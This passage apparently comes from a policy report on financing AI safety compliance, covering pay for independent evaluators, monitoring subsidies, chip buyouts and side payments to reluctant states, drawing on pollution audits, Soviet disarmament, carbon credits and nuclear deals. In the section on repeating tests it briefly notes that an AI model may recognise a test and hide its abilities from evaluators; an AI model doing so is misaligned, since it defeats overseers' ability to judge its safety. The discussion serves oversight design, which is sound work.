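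Random assignment would need some changes too. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn how a client works, as they surely would at a leading AI laboratory. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An assignment of two or three years would give evaluators time to learn a company's systems, but they might also grow friendly with its staff. Back-checks by a different team would help guard against that.

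Governments would probably refuse a single worldwide pool of evaluators. China is unlikely to admit randomly chosen American evaluators to its laboratories, and the United States is just as unlikely to admit Chinese ones. Each party could run its own pool, with a few back-checkers from countries that both sides accept. This arrangement is weaker than the Gujarat system, because a government that wants its developers to succeed could fill its pool with lenient evaluators.

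Repeating an AI evaluator's tests also proves less than repeating a pollution reading. If a second team runs the same tests on the same model and gets similar scores, the first team probably did its work, but the tests may still miss the danger. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to know whether results apply outside the settings where evaluators tested the model. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming and could run cleaner that day, but they couldn't prepare for the surprise visits. An AI model may recognise a test even when its developer has had no warning, and hide its abilities from both teams.

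A fund can measure an evaluator's skill more directly by giving it a problem with a known answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something and then checks whether the monitor reports it. An AI fund could commission ten models with hidden defects, mix them with ordinary ones, and count how many defects each evaluator finds. Developers would have to help build these models. Artificial defects might be easier to find than real ones, but an evaluator that found only two of the ten would still be a poor choice for serious work.

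### What to reward

Every measure of an evaluator's work gives it some reason to do the wrong thing. The remedies below are proposals.

| What the fund rewards | How someone could game it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: agreement with back-checks | The evaluator chooses easy tests that always give the same score | The fund sets some of the tests and adds models with known defects |
| Coverage: the number of models or sites checked | The evaluator does many shallow checks and avoids difficult cases | The fund assigns the cases and sets a minimum amount of work |
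| Faults found | The evaluator reports trivial faults or splits one fault into several | A panel rates how serious each fault is, and the fund caps the payment |
| Faults fixed | The developer leaves easy faults in place, or trains the model to pass only the test that exposed them | The fund pays the developer nothing for fixes, and another team tests them with new methods |

Rewarding developers for fixing faults creates the greatest moral hazard, because a careless developer would have more faults to fix and would collect more money. Paying evaluators per fault found could also distort evaluation, since they would earn less for the same work when a model is safe. The best arrangement is probably a fixed fee that covers the full cost of a careful evaluation, plus a moderate bonus for accuracy, measured by back-checks and by tests on models with known defects.

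Setting a fixed fee that covers the cost of testing matters as much as the bonus. If evaluators must compete on price, the fee may fall below that cost, as it did in Gujarat.

### The shortage of evaluators

The Gujarat pool had more willing auditors than it needed, and 42 firms audited plants in the sample in the first year. AI has only a handful of comparable organisations, and one of them, METR, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many of the best experts own shares in AI companies, so strict conflict-of-interest rules would make the shortage worse. Koivula and Tlaie add that former employees often have to wait before they can sell their shares.

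If Apollo's pilot is a rough guide, evaluating one model takes a team of six people four months, or two person-years of work. Evaluating 60 models a year in this way would take 120 full-time specialists. If the fund back-checked 40% of the evaluations, at a quarter of the original effort each, it would need 12 more. At the $300,000 per specialist assumed earlier, the total is about $40 million a year. If only the ten most capable models were evaluated and back-checked this way, 22 people could do the work for $6.6 million. Either sum is small for an industry of this size, but 132 qualified people without conflicts of interest would be very hard to find.

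Evaluators already use AI to save labour, with mixed results. The Hugging Face investigators delegated much of their analysis to AI agents because they had so much material. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had significantly worse judgment than human researchers, according to Mother Jones. A fund could pay for such tools but should require people to check a sample of the output.

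Long contracts would probably do more to increase the supply. An evaluator with five years of guaranteed income can train junior staff, while one that depends on successive six-week pilots has to hire experts. The fund would also need separate back-checkers. In Gujarat, they came from engineering colleges that could not compete to audit the same plants. Universities and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute could do this for AI, though the specialists they lent would have less time for their own research and tests.

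## Paying companies to monitor, convert or dismantle

Evaluators and inspectors depend on equipment and facilities that only the company can provide, such as meters on its AI chips or a secure room where they can read its records. A stricter agreement might also require companies to give up some of their chips. A compliance fund could share these costs with the companies. However, a badly designed payment can reward a company for doing more harm, as carbon credits for destroying a waste gas did in the 2000s. American payments for dismantling Soviet weapons worked much better, at least while Russia wanted the money.

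### When to pay and when to require

| Method | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-sharing grant: the fund pays part of an approved bill | The work has a clear price and brings the company little benefit | The company inflates the bill |
| Tax credit: the government takes part of the cost off the company's tax | Many profitable companies need the same equipment | It doesn't help companies that owe no tax, and the total cost is hard to predict |
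| Purchase of the restricted asset | Inspectors can count the asset and nobody can easily make more | The seller uses the money to replace it |
| Payment per unit of harm avoided | Outsiders can measure the harm and the price is close to the cost of avoiding it | Companies create more harm so that they can sell its removal |
| Legal duty at the company's expense | The company can afford to comply and the regulator can check | Companies hide violations or move abroad |

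Large, profitable companies should normally be legally required to comply at their own expense. Their customers then pay for the safety of what they buy, and taxpayers don't subsidize a risky business. A subsidy is easier to justify when the operator is small or poor, when a new rule applies to equipment that was legal when the operator bought it, or when the necessary technology doesn't exist yet.

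An international fund can't offer tax credits, because only governments collect taxes, but it could reimburse a party to the agreement that offered them. With a 30% credit, a company that spent $5 million on monitoring would save $1.5 million in tax, but a start-up that was still losing money would save nothing that year because it would owe no tax.

### Dismantling Soviet weapons

In late 1991, as the Soviet Union fell apart, the US Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. This became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which covered Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. According to the Congressional Research Service (2005), it helped these countries eliminate missiles and other delivery systems under the START I treaty, and paid for a storage site for nuclear material from warheads and a plant to destroy chemical weapons.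 The Pentagon mostly hired contractors and supplied equipment, and handed over very little cash.

By 2013 the programme had helped to deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads and destroy more than 900 land-based intercontinental missiles, 33 missile submarines and 155 bombers. The Pentagon had spent roughly $8 billion on it, including work on chemical and biological weapons. Deactivating a warhead meant removing it from its missile, not necessarily dismantling it. START I required many of the cuts anyway, so the money probably mainly made them happen sooner, at a time when Russia could barely pay its soldiers.

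Some of the money was wasted. The Pentagon spent about $95 million on a plant to dispose of liquid rocket fuel and then learned in 2002 that Russia had already used the fuel to launch satellites. It had paid for the plant without a firm commitment from Russia to supply the fuel. An AI fund could make the same mistake by building a secure inspection centre before any developer has agreed to let inspectors use it.

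### Buying weapons uranium

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy uranium from Russian warheads. Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, until it was suitable only for power stations. An American company, USEC, bought the fuel and resold it to electricity companies. For about 20 years the fuel supplied roughly a tenth of American electricity. Russia earned about $17 billion, or $850,000 per warhead, and most of this came from electricity customers.

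The purchase gave Russia no reason to make more weapons-grade uranium. Russia already had far more than it needed, and enriching uranium to weapons grade only to dilute it would have cost more than making reactor fuel directly. Dilution is also hard to undo, since that requires an enrichment plant.

Even so, the deal depended on the uranium market. American producers had accused Soviet suppliers of selling too cheaply, and the United States restricted ordinary uranium imports from Russia. When prices were low in the late 1990s, Russia struggled to sell some of the natural uranium it received under the deal, and Congress provided $325 million to buy it. A fund that relies on customers to pay for a buyout therefore needs money in reserve.

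### Grants for weapons scientists

Western governments also worried that poorly paid weapons scientists would work for states such as Iran or North Korea. Science centres in Moscow and Kyiv gave these scientists grants for civilian research. For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists with relevant knowledge. One-fifth said they would consider working in a "rogue" state, but those who had received Western grants were less willing. Ball and Gerber judged the aid programmes an overall success.

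This evidence is useful because the same researchers had complained in PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* that they had seen no evidence that the programmes were effective. But scientists who say they would consider a job may not take it. The grants also did not go to scientists at random, so recipients may have been less interested in such jobs to begin with.

The grants also addressed only one way for knowledge to spread. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a shift from emigration to the training of foreign specialists at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In 1998, for instance, Russia closed a training programme for Iranian students in St Petersburg. According to a report from the National Academies Press, one or two determined spies could do serious damage whatever happened to their colleagues. Similar grants would influence leading AI researchers even less, because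 they are extremely well paid and have many legal employers to choose from.

### Why Russia stopped cooperating

In October 2012, Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement behind Cooperative Threat Reduction, which expired the following June. It said it could now pay for the work itself. It also disliked terms that protected American contractors from liability for accidents, and was wary of giving Americans access to sensitive sites. A narrower agreement kept some nuclear work going, but relations collapsed after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and at the end of that year Russia refused most further help with securing its nuclear material. Russia left the Moscow science centre in 2015. The uranium purchase had ended in 2013 because Russia had delivered all 500 tonnes.

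Russia accepted foreign inspectors and contractors in 1992, when it badly needed money, but was less willing by 2012, when it was richer. Leading AI companies are closer to Russia's position in 2012. They can pay for their own monitoring and have secrets to protect, so they may not want a grant that comes with inspectors.

### How carbon credits rewarded pollution

Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, rich countries could meet part of their climate targets by paying for emissions cuts in developing countries. Each credit from its Clean Development Mechanism represented one tonne of carbon dioxide. Some of the cheapest credits came from factories that made the refrigerant HCFC-22 and destroyed the waste gas HFC-23 that this produced. The rules treated a tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

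Wara (2006), in *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*, worked out what this meant for a factory. The figures are for each kilogram of HCFC-22 it made:

1. The process left about 0.03 kg of HFC-23.
2. Destroying that much was worth 0.351 credits (0.03 × 11,700 ÷ 1,000).
3. At €9 per credit, the factory earned €3.16.
4. Burning the gas cost about €0.09, which left a profit of €3.07.
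5. The HCFC-22 itself sold for about €1.60.

A factory could therefore earn almost twice as much from destroying its waste as from selling its product. One that produced 200 tonnes of HFC-23 a year could sell about €21 million of credits and spend about €590,000 on destroying the gas. Destroying all HFC-23 in the developing world would have cost about $31 million a year, but Wara expected buyers to pay €250–750 million a year for destroying about two-thirds of it.

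The scheme's designers foresaw some of the danger, so they excluded new factories and limited each existing factory's credits according to its production in a baseline period. But that period included years when owners already knew about the credits. Wara found that participating factories reported waste averaging 2.99% of their output, just under the 3% maximum the rules would credit, although a DuPont factory in the United States had cut its waste to 1.3%. Participating factories' production also grew by 50% over the baseline period, compared with a forecast of 33% for the industry. Wara calls this evidence circumstantial, since demand for refrigerants might have grown faster than expected.

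Later data strengthened the case. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it than in periods when they could. The scheme's rules also seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made.

Something similar happened in Russia under Joint Implementation, another Kyoto scheme. In 2011 the operators of three chemical plants removed safeguards from their crediting methods and raised production of HFC-23 and another greenhouse gas to unprecedented levels (Davis 2015, *Joint Implementation has undermined global climate ambition, study finds*). They then earned more credits for destroying the extra gas.

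Governments also had a reason not to regulate. If China had required its factories to destroy HFC-23, they might no longer have qualified for credits, because the emission cuts would have happened anyway. China instead taxed the income from HFC-23 credits at 65%. This took much of the windfall from the companies, but it gave the government a financial interest in keeping the scheme going.

### The rule changes and a dispute about the damage

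*The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) describes how the crediting rules became stricter in stages. The first two versions credited waste of up to 4% of output and set no fixed limit on output. The next three lowered the maximum to 3% and capped the output that could earn credits at each factory's past peak. After complaints from campaigners, the scheme's board suspended the method in 2010, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011). A sixth version cut the maximum to 1%.

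On the buying side, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) went further and banned HFC-23 credits from the EU's carbon market from January 2013, apart from a four-month transition. The Commission argued that the countries with most of the factories could afford to make such cheap cuts themselves. It also noted that EU states were helping to pay for the phase-out of HCFC-22 through the ozone fund while European companies bought credits that encouraged its production. New Zealand also banned the credits.

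Munnings and colleagues are less sure that the credits increased total emissions. The limits on each factory stayed the same while demand for HCFC-22 grew, so some factories destroyed gas without earning credits. For 12 projects in China and Mexico, they estimate that this unrewarded destruction roughly cancelled out the undeserved credits. The estimate depends on how much gas the factories would have produced without the scheme, which nobody can observe. Even if it is right, buyers paid many times what the cuts cost.

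### What happened when the credits ended

The credits did get factories to destroy the gas. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, used atmospheric measurements to show that global emissions fell from 13,300 tonnes in 2006 to 9,600 in 2009, partly because of the scheme. Emissions rose again as the scheme wound down, reaching 14,500 tonnes in 2014. Some factories had apparently switched off incinerators they already owned.

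Governments then turned to legal requirements. In October 2016, India ordered its five producers to destroy the gas without foreign help. Centre for Science and Environment's *At Kigali climate meet, India announces domestic law to eliminate emissions* (2016) praised the order and called it unfair for companies that had earned so much from credits to ask for more. Business Standard reported that, according to India's environment minister, companies would have to pay the cost themselves and keep their incinerators running. China reported that it had cut its emissions by 98% in 2017.

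According to reported figures, global HFC-23 emissions had fallen to about 2,400 tonnes in 2017, but Stanley and colleagues found that they reached a record 15,900 tonnes in 2018. Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment has also required parties to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) estimates that emissions fell by 19% between 2019 and 2023 but were still five times what countries had reported for 2021. Eastern China accounted for about a third of the gap. India reported no emissions for 2021 and 2022, but this can't be checked with the existing measuring stations.

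A legal duty to destroy HFC-23 would clearly have been cheaper, but it would have needed independent measurement to work. Governments could have required factories to destroy the gas, covered the actual cost for poor factories, and put instruments on the incinerators. Even if costs had been 50% above Wara's estimate, destroying all of the developing world's HFC-23 would have cost less than $50 million a year.

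### Monitoring equipment and inspection rooms

The closest match to an incinerator in an AI agreement would be equipment that records what a company's chips are doing. It would have to be tamper-evident, so that inspectors could tell if somebody had opened or altered it. Nuclear inspectors have used tamper-evident seals and cameras for decades. Equipment that can distinguish a permitted AI workload from a forbidden one without revealing trade secrets is much less mature.

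A fund could do the most good by paying to develop this technology, because no single company has much reason to invest in a device whose main purpose is to reassure its rivals and foreign governments. The fund could support several designs, pay independent teams to attack them, and make a large final payment only for a design that survives. It would then publish the design so that any manufacturer could produce it. Companies and governments could also examine the published design, so they would trust it more than one supplied by a rival.

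Cost-sharing grants are better suited to installing the equipment in existing data centres. If the fund pays a fixed amount per chip, that amount should be well below what a chip can earn, so that nobody buys chips to collect the grant.

Running the equipment may cost more than buying it. START I allowed American and Soviet inspectors to stay permanently at certain missile factories, while its successor, New START, relied more on periodic visits and exchanges of data. Wasil and colleagues suggest that cost and greater trust were both reasons for the change. In AI, a fund could save money by using automatic records for most sites and sending inspectors only when the records look wrong.

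Secure inspection rooms also suit a grant, because they are of little commercial use to the operator. At an assumed $3 million each, rooms for 30 data centres would cost $90 million. Operators with nearby sites could share a room, but companies might refuse to bring records to a building their competitors also use. The inspectors' organisation should own the equipment inside, so that the operator can't easily alter it between visits.

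### Buying or gathering AI chips

A more ambitious agreement might reduce the number of AI chips that companies can use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft agreement in 2025 under which states would move all but small groups of advanced chips into declared, monitored data centres. A government could also buy and destroy chips, much as the United States helped destroy Soviet missiles.

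Buying out chip owners would be very expensive. If a chip earns its owner $8,000 a year after electricity and staff costs and has three useful years left, the owner would want about $24,000 for it. At that price, a million chips would cost $24 billion, more than Russia earned from 20 years of uranium sales.

The sellers could then spend the money on newer chips. If factories made five million chips a year, they would replace the missing million in about ten weeks. Russia had no such reason to make more weapons uranium. A chip buyout therefore makes sense only alongside a limit on production or sales, and most of the effect would come from the limit.

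Gathering chips in monitored sites would be cheaper than buying them because the owners could keep using them. For 10,000 chips, two weeks of downtime at $2 per chip per hour would cost $6.7 million. If moving and reinstalling them cost another $10 million, the total would be about $17 million, or 7% of the $240 million needed to buy them. The chips would stay useful, as the uranium did in power stations, but a company can return a chip to forbidden use within minutes, so monitoring would have to continue for as long as the chips remained useful. Owners would also hesitate to move chips to another country because its government could seize them.

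Paying per unit of harm avoided would probably work worst. If a fund paid $2,000 a year for every chip an operator switched off, operators would offer old chips they were about to retire and keep the best ones running. Paying developers to cancel dangerous training runs would be even worse, because a developer could announce a run just to be paid for cancelling it, whereas a chemical factory had to make the gas before it could sell the credits.

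### Whether a subsidy can move a frontier company

Most plausible subsidies would be tiny compared with what the largest AI companies spend. Meta's capital spending was about $72 billion in 2025, so in an average four days it spent more than the $695 million the ozone fund will have for 2027–2029. In the data-centre example in the section on the ozone fund, monitoring had an incremental cost of about $500 per chip over three years. For a company with a million chips, that is $167 million a year, or 0.2% of Meta's capital spending, and a grant for half of it would equal 0.1%.

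If monitoring delayed a model expected to earn $10 billion a year by one week, the developer would lose about $192 million in sales, more than a full year of monitoring would cost. A company that objects to monitoring will mostly be worried about delays and trade secrets, and a grant for equipment does little to address either concern.

Monitoring takes a larger share of a small operator's revenue because some costs don't shrink with the size of the data centre. A company with 500 chips, rented out 70% of the time at $2 an hour, would take in about $6 million a year. Four monitoring staff at $200,000 each would use up 13% of that. A grant, or a monitoring team shared with other operators, could determine whether such a company complies or closes.

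For the largest companies, regulators have stronger tools than money. They can refuse permission to train or sell a model until the monitoring works. Parties could also agree to accept each other's inspections, which would save a company from repeating the same checks in ten countries. That might be worth more to a developer than any subsidy and would cost the fund very little.

### Limits in trade and state-aid law

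The World Trade Organization's agreement on subsidies limits how governments can design these payments. It bans subsidies that depend on exports or on buying domestic goods. Even a government that distrusted foreign suppliers therefore could not restrict grants to monitoring equipment made at home, unless an exception applied, such as the one for national security. The agreement allows other subsidies to particular companies or industries, but countries whose industries suffer can challenge them or impose extra duties on the subsidised goods.

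The WTO's subsidies agreement once protected some payments that helped companies adapt to new environmental rules. The payments had to be one-off, cover no more than 20% of the cost and be open to every firm that could use the new equipment. That protection expired at the end of 1999, and it never covered AI safety. Paying through an international fund would not necessarily avoid the agreement's rules, because they also cover government payments to a "funding mechanism". However, enforcement is weak because the WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019.

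EU law is stricter. Member states generally need the European Commission's approval for aid that favours particular companies and could distort competition, and a company that receives illegal aid has to repay it with interest. Aid of up to €300,000 per company over three years is exempt, which might pay for one member of staff but not for monitoring a large data centre. In environmental policy, the EU usually doesn't let governments pay companies to meet EU standards that are already in force. If it treated AI safety the same way, governments would have to offer grants before a standard took effect.

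A grant is most likely to survive a legal challenge if it covers only part of the incremental cost, is open to every operator on the same terms, and lets operators buy approved equipment from any country. These conditions also limit waste. But they would prevent a government from reserving the money for its own AI companies, and its legislature may be most willing to fund a grant that does so.

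## Bringing in states that would rather stay out

Nobody can order a state to join an AI agreement the way a government can order a company on its territory to install monitoring equipment. Some states would lose by joining even if the world gained overall. A country with a promising AI industry might have to hold it back, while a country without one might see only drawbacks. A side payment is a transfer meant to persuade such a state to join. It has to cover at least what the state would lose by joining, but whether it works also depends on what happens to states that refuse.

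### Why payments work best beside a cost of staying out

Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* that states usually care only about their own interests, so a treaty has to change what is in their interest. One of his main cases is the 1911 treaty on North Pacific fur seals. Japanese and Canadian hunters were killing seals at sea and destroying herds that bred on American and Russian islands. Under the treaty, Japan and Canada gave up hunting at sea, and in return the United States and Russia each gave 15% of the skins they took on land to Japan and another 15% to Canada. The members also banned imports of skins from seals killed at sea, so an outsider would have struggled to sell any. The treaty lasted 30 years.

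A side payment makes sense only if the other members gain more from a new member joining than it loses. Suppose three rich states would each gain $50 million a year if a fourth joined, and the fourth would lose $70 million. The three could pay it about $23 million each and still gain. But each would rather let the other two pay $35 million apiece and keep its full $50 million. A payment that brings in one state can therefore tempt another to leave. Barrett finds that side payments increase participation most when states differ greatly, so that those with a lot at stake can pay those with little.

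A penalty for staying out eases both problems, because it reduces the payment the reluctant state needs and gives the payers a reason to stay in. In the invented example below, a state with ten equal trading partners would lose $70 million a year by joining. While the state stays out, each partner that joins stops selling it AI chips and buying its AI services, which costs the state $9 million a year.

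| Partners that have joined | Yearly cost of staying out | Payment still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $70 million |
| 2 | $18 million | $52 million |
| 4 | $36 million | $34 million |
| 6 | $54 million | $16 million |
| 8 | $72 million | $0 |

Payments matter most at the start, when trade restrictions are least believable. Two members that cut off trade with everyone else would mostly hurt themselves. As membership grows, trade restrictions gradually replace payments. A fund should offer early joiners better terms than latecomers, or states will gain by waiting.

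The Montreal Protocol combined trade restrictions with funding. The 1987 text restricted trade with non-members, but China and India did not join until 1991 and 1992, after the parties had created the ozone fund. India had been planning to produce more CFCs. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, it changed course as its potential export market shrank and members promised to help pay for the phase-out. Because India faced both incentives, its decision can't show how much either would have achieved alone.

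Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. He proposes separate, linked climate agreements on individual gases. AI negotiators could likewise separate incident reporting from limits on training, so a state that refuses the limits can still join the reporting system cheaply. Side payments also make restrictions more legitimate. A poor country can fairly complain if others punish it for not doing work it can't afford, but its complaint is much weaker if they have offered to pay.

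States also have to believe they will be paid. *Side Payments in World Politics* argues that side payments work only when they are credible, which requires a binding agreement, and that it is unclear what makes an agreement between states binding. Princeton SPIA's *When Do Side Payments Between Countries Generate Positive Results* points out that industrial countries have paid developing countries billions less in climate money than they promised. A government that remembers this will want some of its payment before it gives anything up. Donors could deposit the rest with a development bank, which would release it when inspectors confirmed compliance.

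### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the best-known attempt at offering technology in exchange for restraint. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology, an exchange that the IAEA Bulletin (2005) describes as a system of rewards. The IAEA also provides much of this help through its Technical Cooperation programme, with projects ranging from cancer treatment and crop breeding to nuclear power.

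Nearly every country has joined the NPT, and very few members have built nuclear weapons. But most members never wanted them, so these numbers are weak evidence of what the help achieved.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined whether help from the IAEA's Technical Cooperation programme made states more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Earlier research had linked nuclear assistance from other countries to weapons programmes but had left out Technical Cooperation, the most widely available kind of assistance. Brown and Kaplow compared the agency's projects since 1972 with states' weapons programmes and found that states that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, such as processing uranium or handling spent fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons.

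The help may not have caused the programmes. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for this kind of help, so its plans may have prompted the requests. Even if so, the bargain failed to keep out states that meant to cheat.

Other researchers are less worried. Hymans (2011), who studied Yugoslavia, argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often seriously hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that such programs rarely lead to weapons in large part because governments that feared proliferation intervened to prevent it. If that is right, the danger was real but manageable, and an AI fund that handed out sensitive technology would need similar vigilance to expect the same result.

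The reward was also less conditional than the treaty suggests. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009) lists IAEA aid between 1997 and 2007 to countries that had never joined the NPT. A state that can get aid without joining has less reason to join. Cuba, Indonesia and other developing countries complained that the IAEA's board was using the aid programme as a political tool when it cancelled or suspended some projects in Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*. Western diplomats answered that the board could not support projects that might lead to weapons.

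An AI fund could avoid some of this by offering rewards far removed from the capability it is meant to restrain. Crop breeding was safer to share than fuel processing, and a tool for reading medical scans is likewise safer than a large computing cluster. The agreement should also specify who can suspend the benefits and on what evidence.

### North Korea's reactors

In 1994, the United States tried a bargain with a single reluctant state, North Korea, which had threatened to leave the NPT. North Korea had an operating reactor that could produce plutonium for weapons and was building two larger ones. Under the Agreed Framework, it would shut the programme down in exchange for fuel and safer reactors.

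| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its plutonium reactors and reprocessing plant, with inspectors present | It kept the freeze until December 2002, then expelled the inspectors |
| North Korea stays in the NPT, later accepts full inspections and dismantles the sites | It never reached the later stages and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 |
| The United States and its partners supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year | Oil arrived, often late, until they stopped it in November 2002 |
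| They build two power reactors by a target date of 2003 | Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002; the project ended in 2006, about a third complete |
| The United States eases trade restrictions and moves towards normal relations | It lifted many sanctions in 2000, but the countries never opened embassies |

The deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in October 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

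The deal delayed North Korea's plutonium production at a reasonable price, but it did not bring a lasting change of policy. The frozen reactors made no plutonium for eight years. If North Korea had finished the larger ones, all three together could have produced enough for dozens of weapons a year. South Korea and Japan had agreed to pay most of the estimated $4.6 billion for the new reactors, but the partners had spent only part of it when the deal broke down.

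The design had two weaknesses that an AI agreement could easily repeat. First, inspectors watched only the plutonium sites, so North Korea could turn to uranium elsewhere. A government that accepts money to limit large training runs could likewise improve existing models in ways that nobody monitors. Second, the main reward came years after the freeze began, and each side could point to the other's delays. Smaller, more frequent exchanges would have given each side fewer excuses and less to lose from any one breach.

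### What AI proposals would offer

"Benefit sharing" is the usual name for AI schemes of this kind. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) define it as efforts to widen or speed up international access to the benefits of AI. They describe three options: sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, or the money that AI earns. Some supporters mainly want to help poorer countries, but the transfers become side payments when the provider makes them conditional on joining a safety agreement. Dennis and colleagues discuss this conditional arrangement as a possible "grand bargain" modelled on nuclear cooperation.

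Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, rely more on penalties for staying out. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries, not individual companies. To qualify, a country would have to license large training runs, AI companies and data centres, and show that it enforces the licences. Members could then refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The organisation would also help states without a capable regulator by monitoring companies on their behalf if they asked.

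| What is on offer | Likely condition | Can the provider withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time on cloud computers | Membership, and no forbidden uses | Yes, within hours |
| Chips in the recipient's own data centre | Membership and monitoring | Not easily, though the provider can stop further deliveries |
| Use of a model over the internet | Membership and rules on use | Yes, within hours |
| A model that anyone can download | None that the provider can enforce later | No |
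| A share of AI profits or tax revenue | Membership, or low national income | Future payments only |
| Trade in AI products and chips | Certification of the country's regulation | Yes, though chips already delivered stay there |

Trager and colleagues would strengthen their scheme by certifying a country only if its own laws include the trade restrictions. Members would then punish outsiders by default and have to coordinate to avoid it, whereas most treaties require coordination before any punishment. The weakness is that if one large market left, others could follow. Import bans would also be hard to apply, because a customs officer can't tell whether engineers used an uncertified AI model to help design a car. Export controls on chips are more practical because few companies make chips.

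The United States tried a version of conditional access in January 2025, when it published a rule that capped most countries' purchases of advanced AI chips and offered larger quantities to operators that met security requirements. That May, days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. A government that had changed its laws to qualify would have done so for nothing, which is a good reason to write such offers into an agreement that one party can't cancel alone.

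Sharing profits has similar problems. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal that Dennis and colleagues discuss, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable share of world output. They would promise this early, while it still cost them nothing. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and owed any excess to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring. A state should therefore not give up anything valuable in return for such a voluntary promise.

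The value of an offer also depends on what the state can get elsewhere. Dennis and colleagues note that most of the world could already use free, downloadable models close to the best available, so access to a slightly better one might be a weak incentive. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access. For their governments, fibre-optic cables and electricity may be worth more than any model, and carry very little risk. Existing schemes are small. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank approved only about $8 million in financing to help foreign buyers purchase American AI technology.

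### Three objections

Sharing computing power could spread the capability that the agreement is meant to restrain, and it could make a race more likely. A state that is far behind may not bother to compete, but a gift that narrows the gap could persuade it to try. Dennis and colleagues suggest several safeguards. A cloud provider can check what kind of work its customers are running, and a developer can offer access to a model over the internet without handing over the model. They also mention controls built into the chips, though these need much more research. The simplest precaution is to offer cash, infrastructure or narrow applications instead of large amounts of computing power. Cash can also buy chips, so the export controls would still have to work.

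Side payments could also encourage threats. If a fund pays one government $70 million because it threatens to leave, nine others that would have stayed without payment may make the same threat, and the total could reach $700 million. North Korea used this tactic for years. In 1993 it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the withdrawal shortly before it was due to take effect.

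A fund can protect itself by setting its terms in advance and offering them to every state in a category, as the ozone fund roughly does, and by refusing extra money to states that threaten to leave. Trade restrictions also help, because a threat to leave is less convincing when leaving is expensive. Neither measure would fully protect a fund from a state whose departure would be so dangerous that the others would pay it to stay.

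Dependence is the hardest objection to answer, because the same features make a benefit useful for both enforcement and coercion. A hospital system that runs on a foreign model stops working if the provider cuts it off. Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 showed that customers who have done nothing wrong can lose access too. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could restrict a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to ease the restrictions in exchange for concessions. They also worry that monitoring conditions could limit how poorer countries use what they receive.

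The agreement could reduce this danger by letting a provider suspend access only after an independent panel has found a breach and the recipient has had several months' notice. Services such as hospitals could be exempt. Recipients could also take cash and choose their own supplier. These protections would make withdrawal slower and weaken it as a threat, so the fund would need other penalties for serious breaches. They are probably still worth including, because governments that fear dependence may not join at all.

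### What developing countries want

Developing countries' statements at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 give some idea of what would persuade them to join. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects these statements, which differ widely. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of Congo backed a proposed UN capacity-building fund and linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt, of which it is the world's largest producer. A fund could meet many of these requests directly.

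Other states mainly wanted influence. Barbados said that every state should have the chance to shape the rules, and South Africa asked for an African role in setting them. Seats on the governing body would matter more to them than a larger grant. Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow the most advanced AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", so it would probably expect guaranteed access in return for supporting limits.

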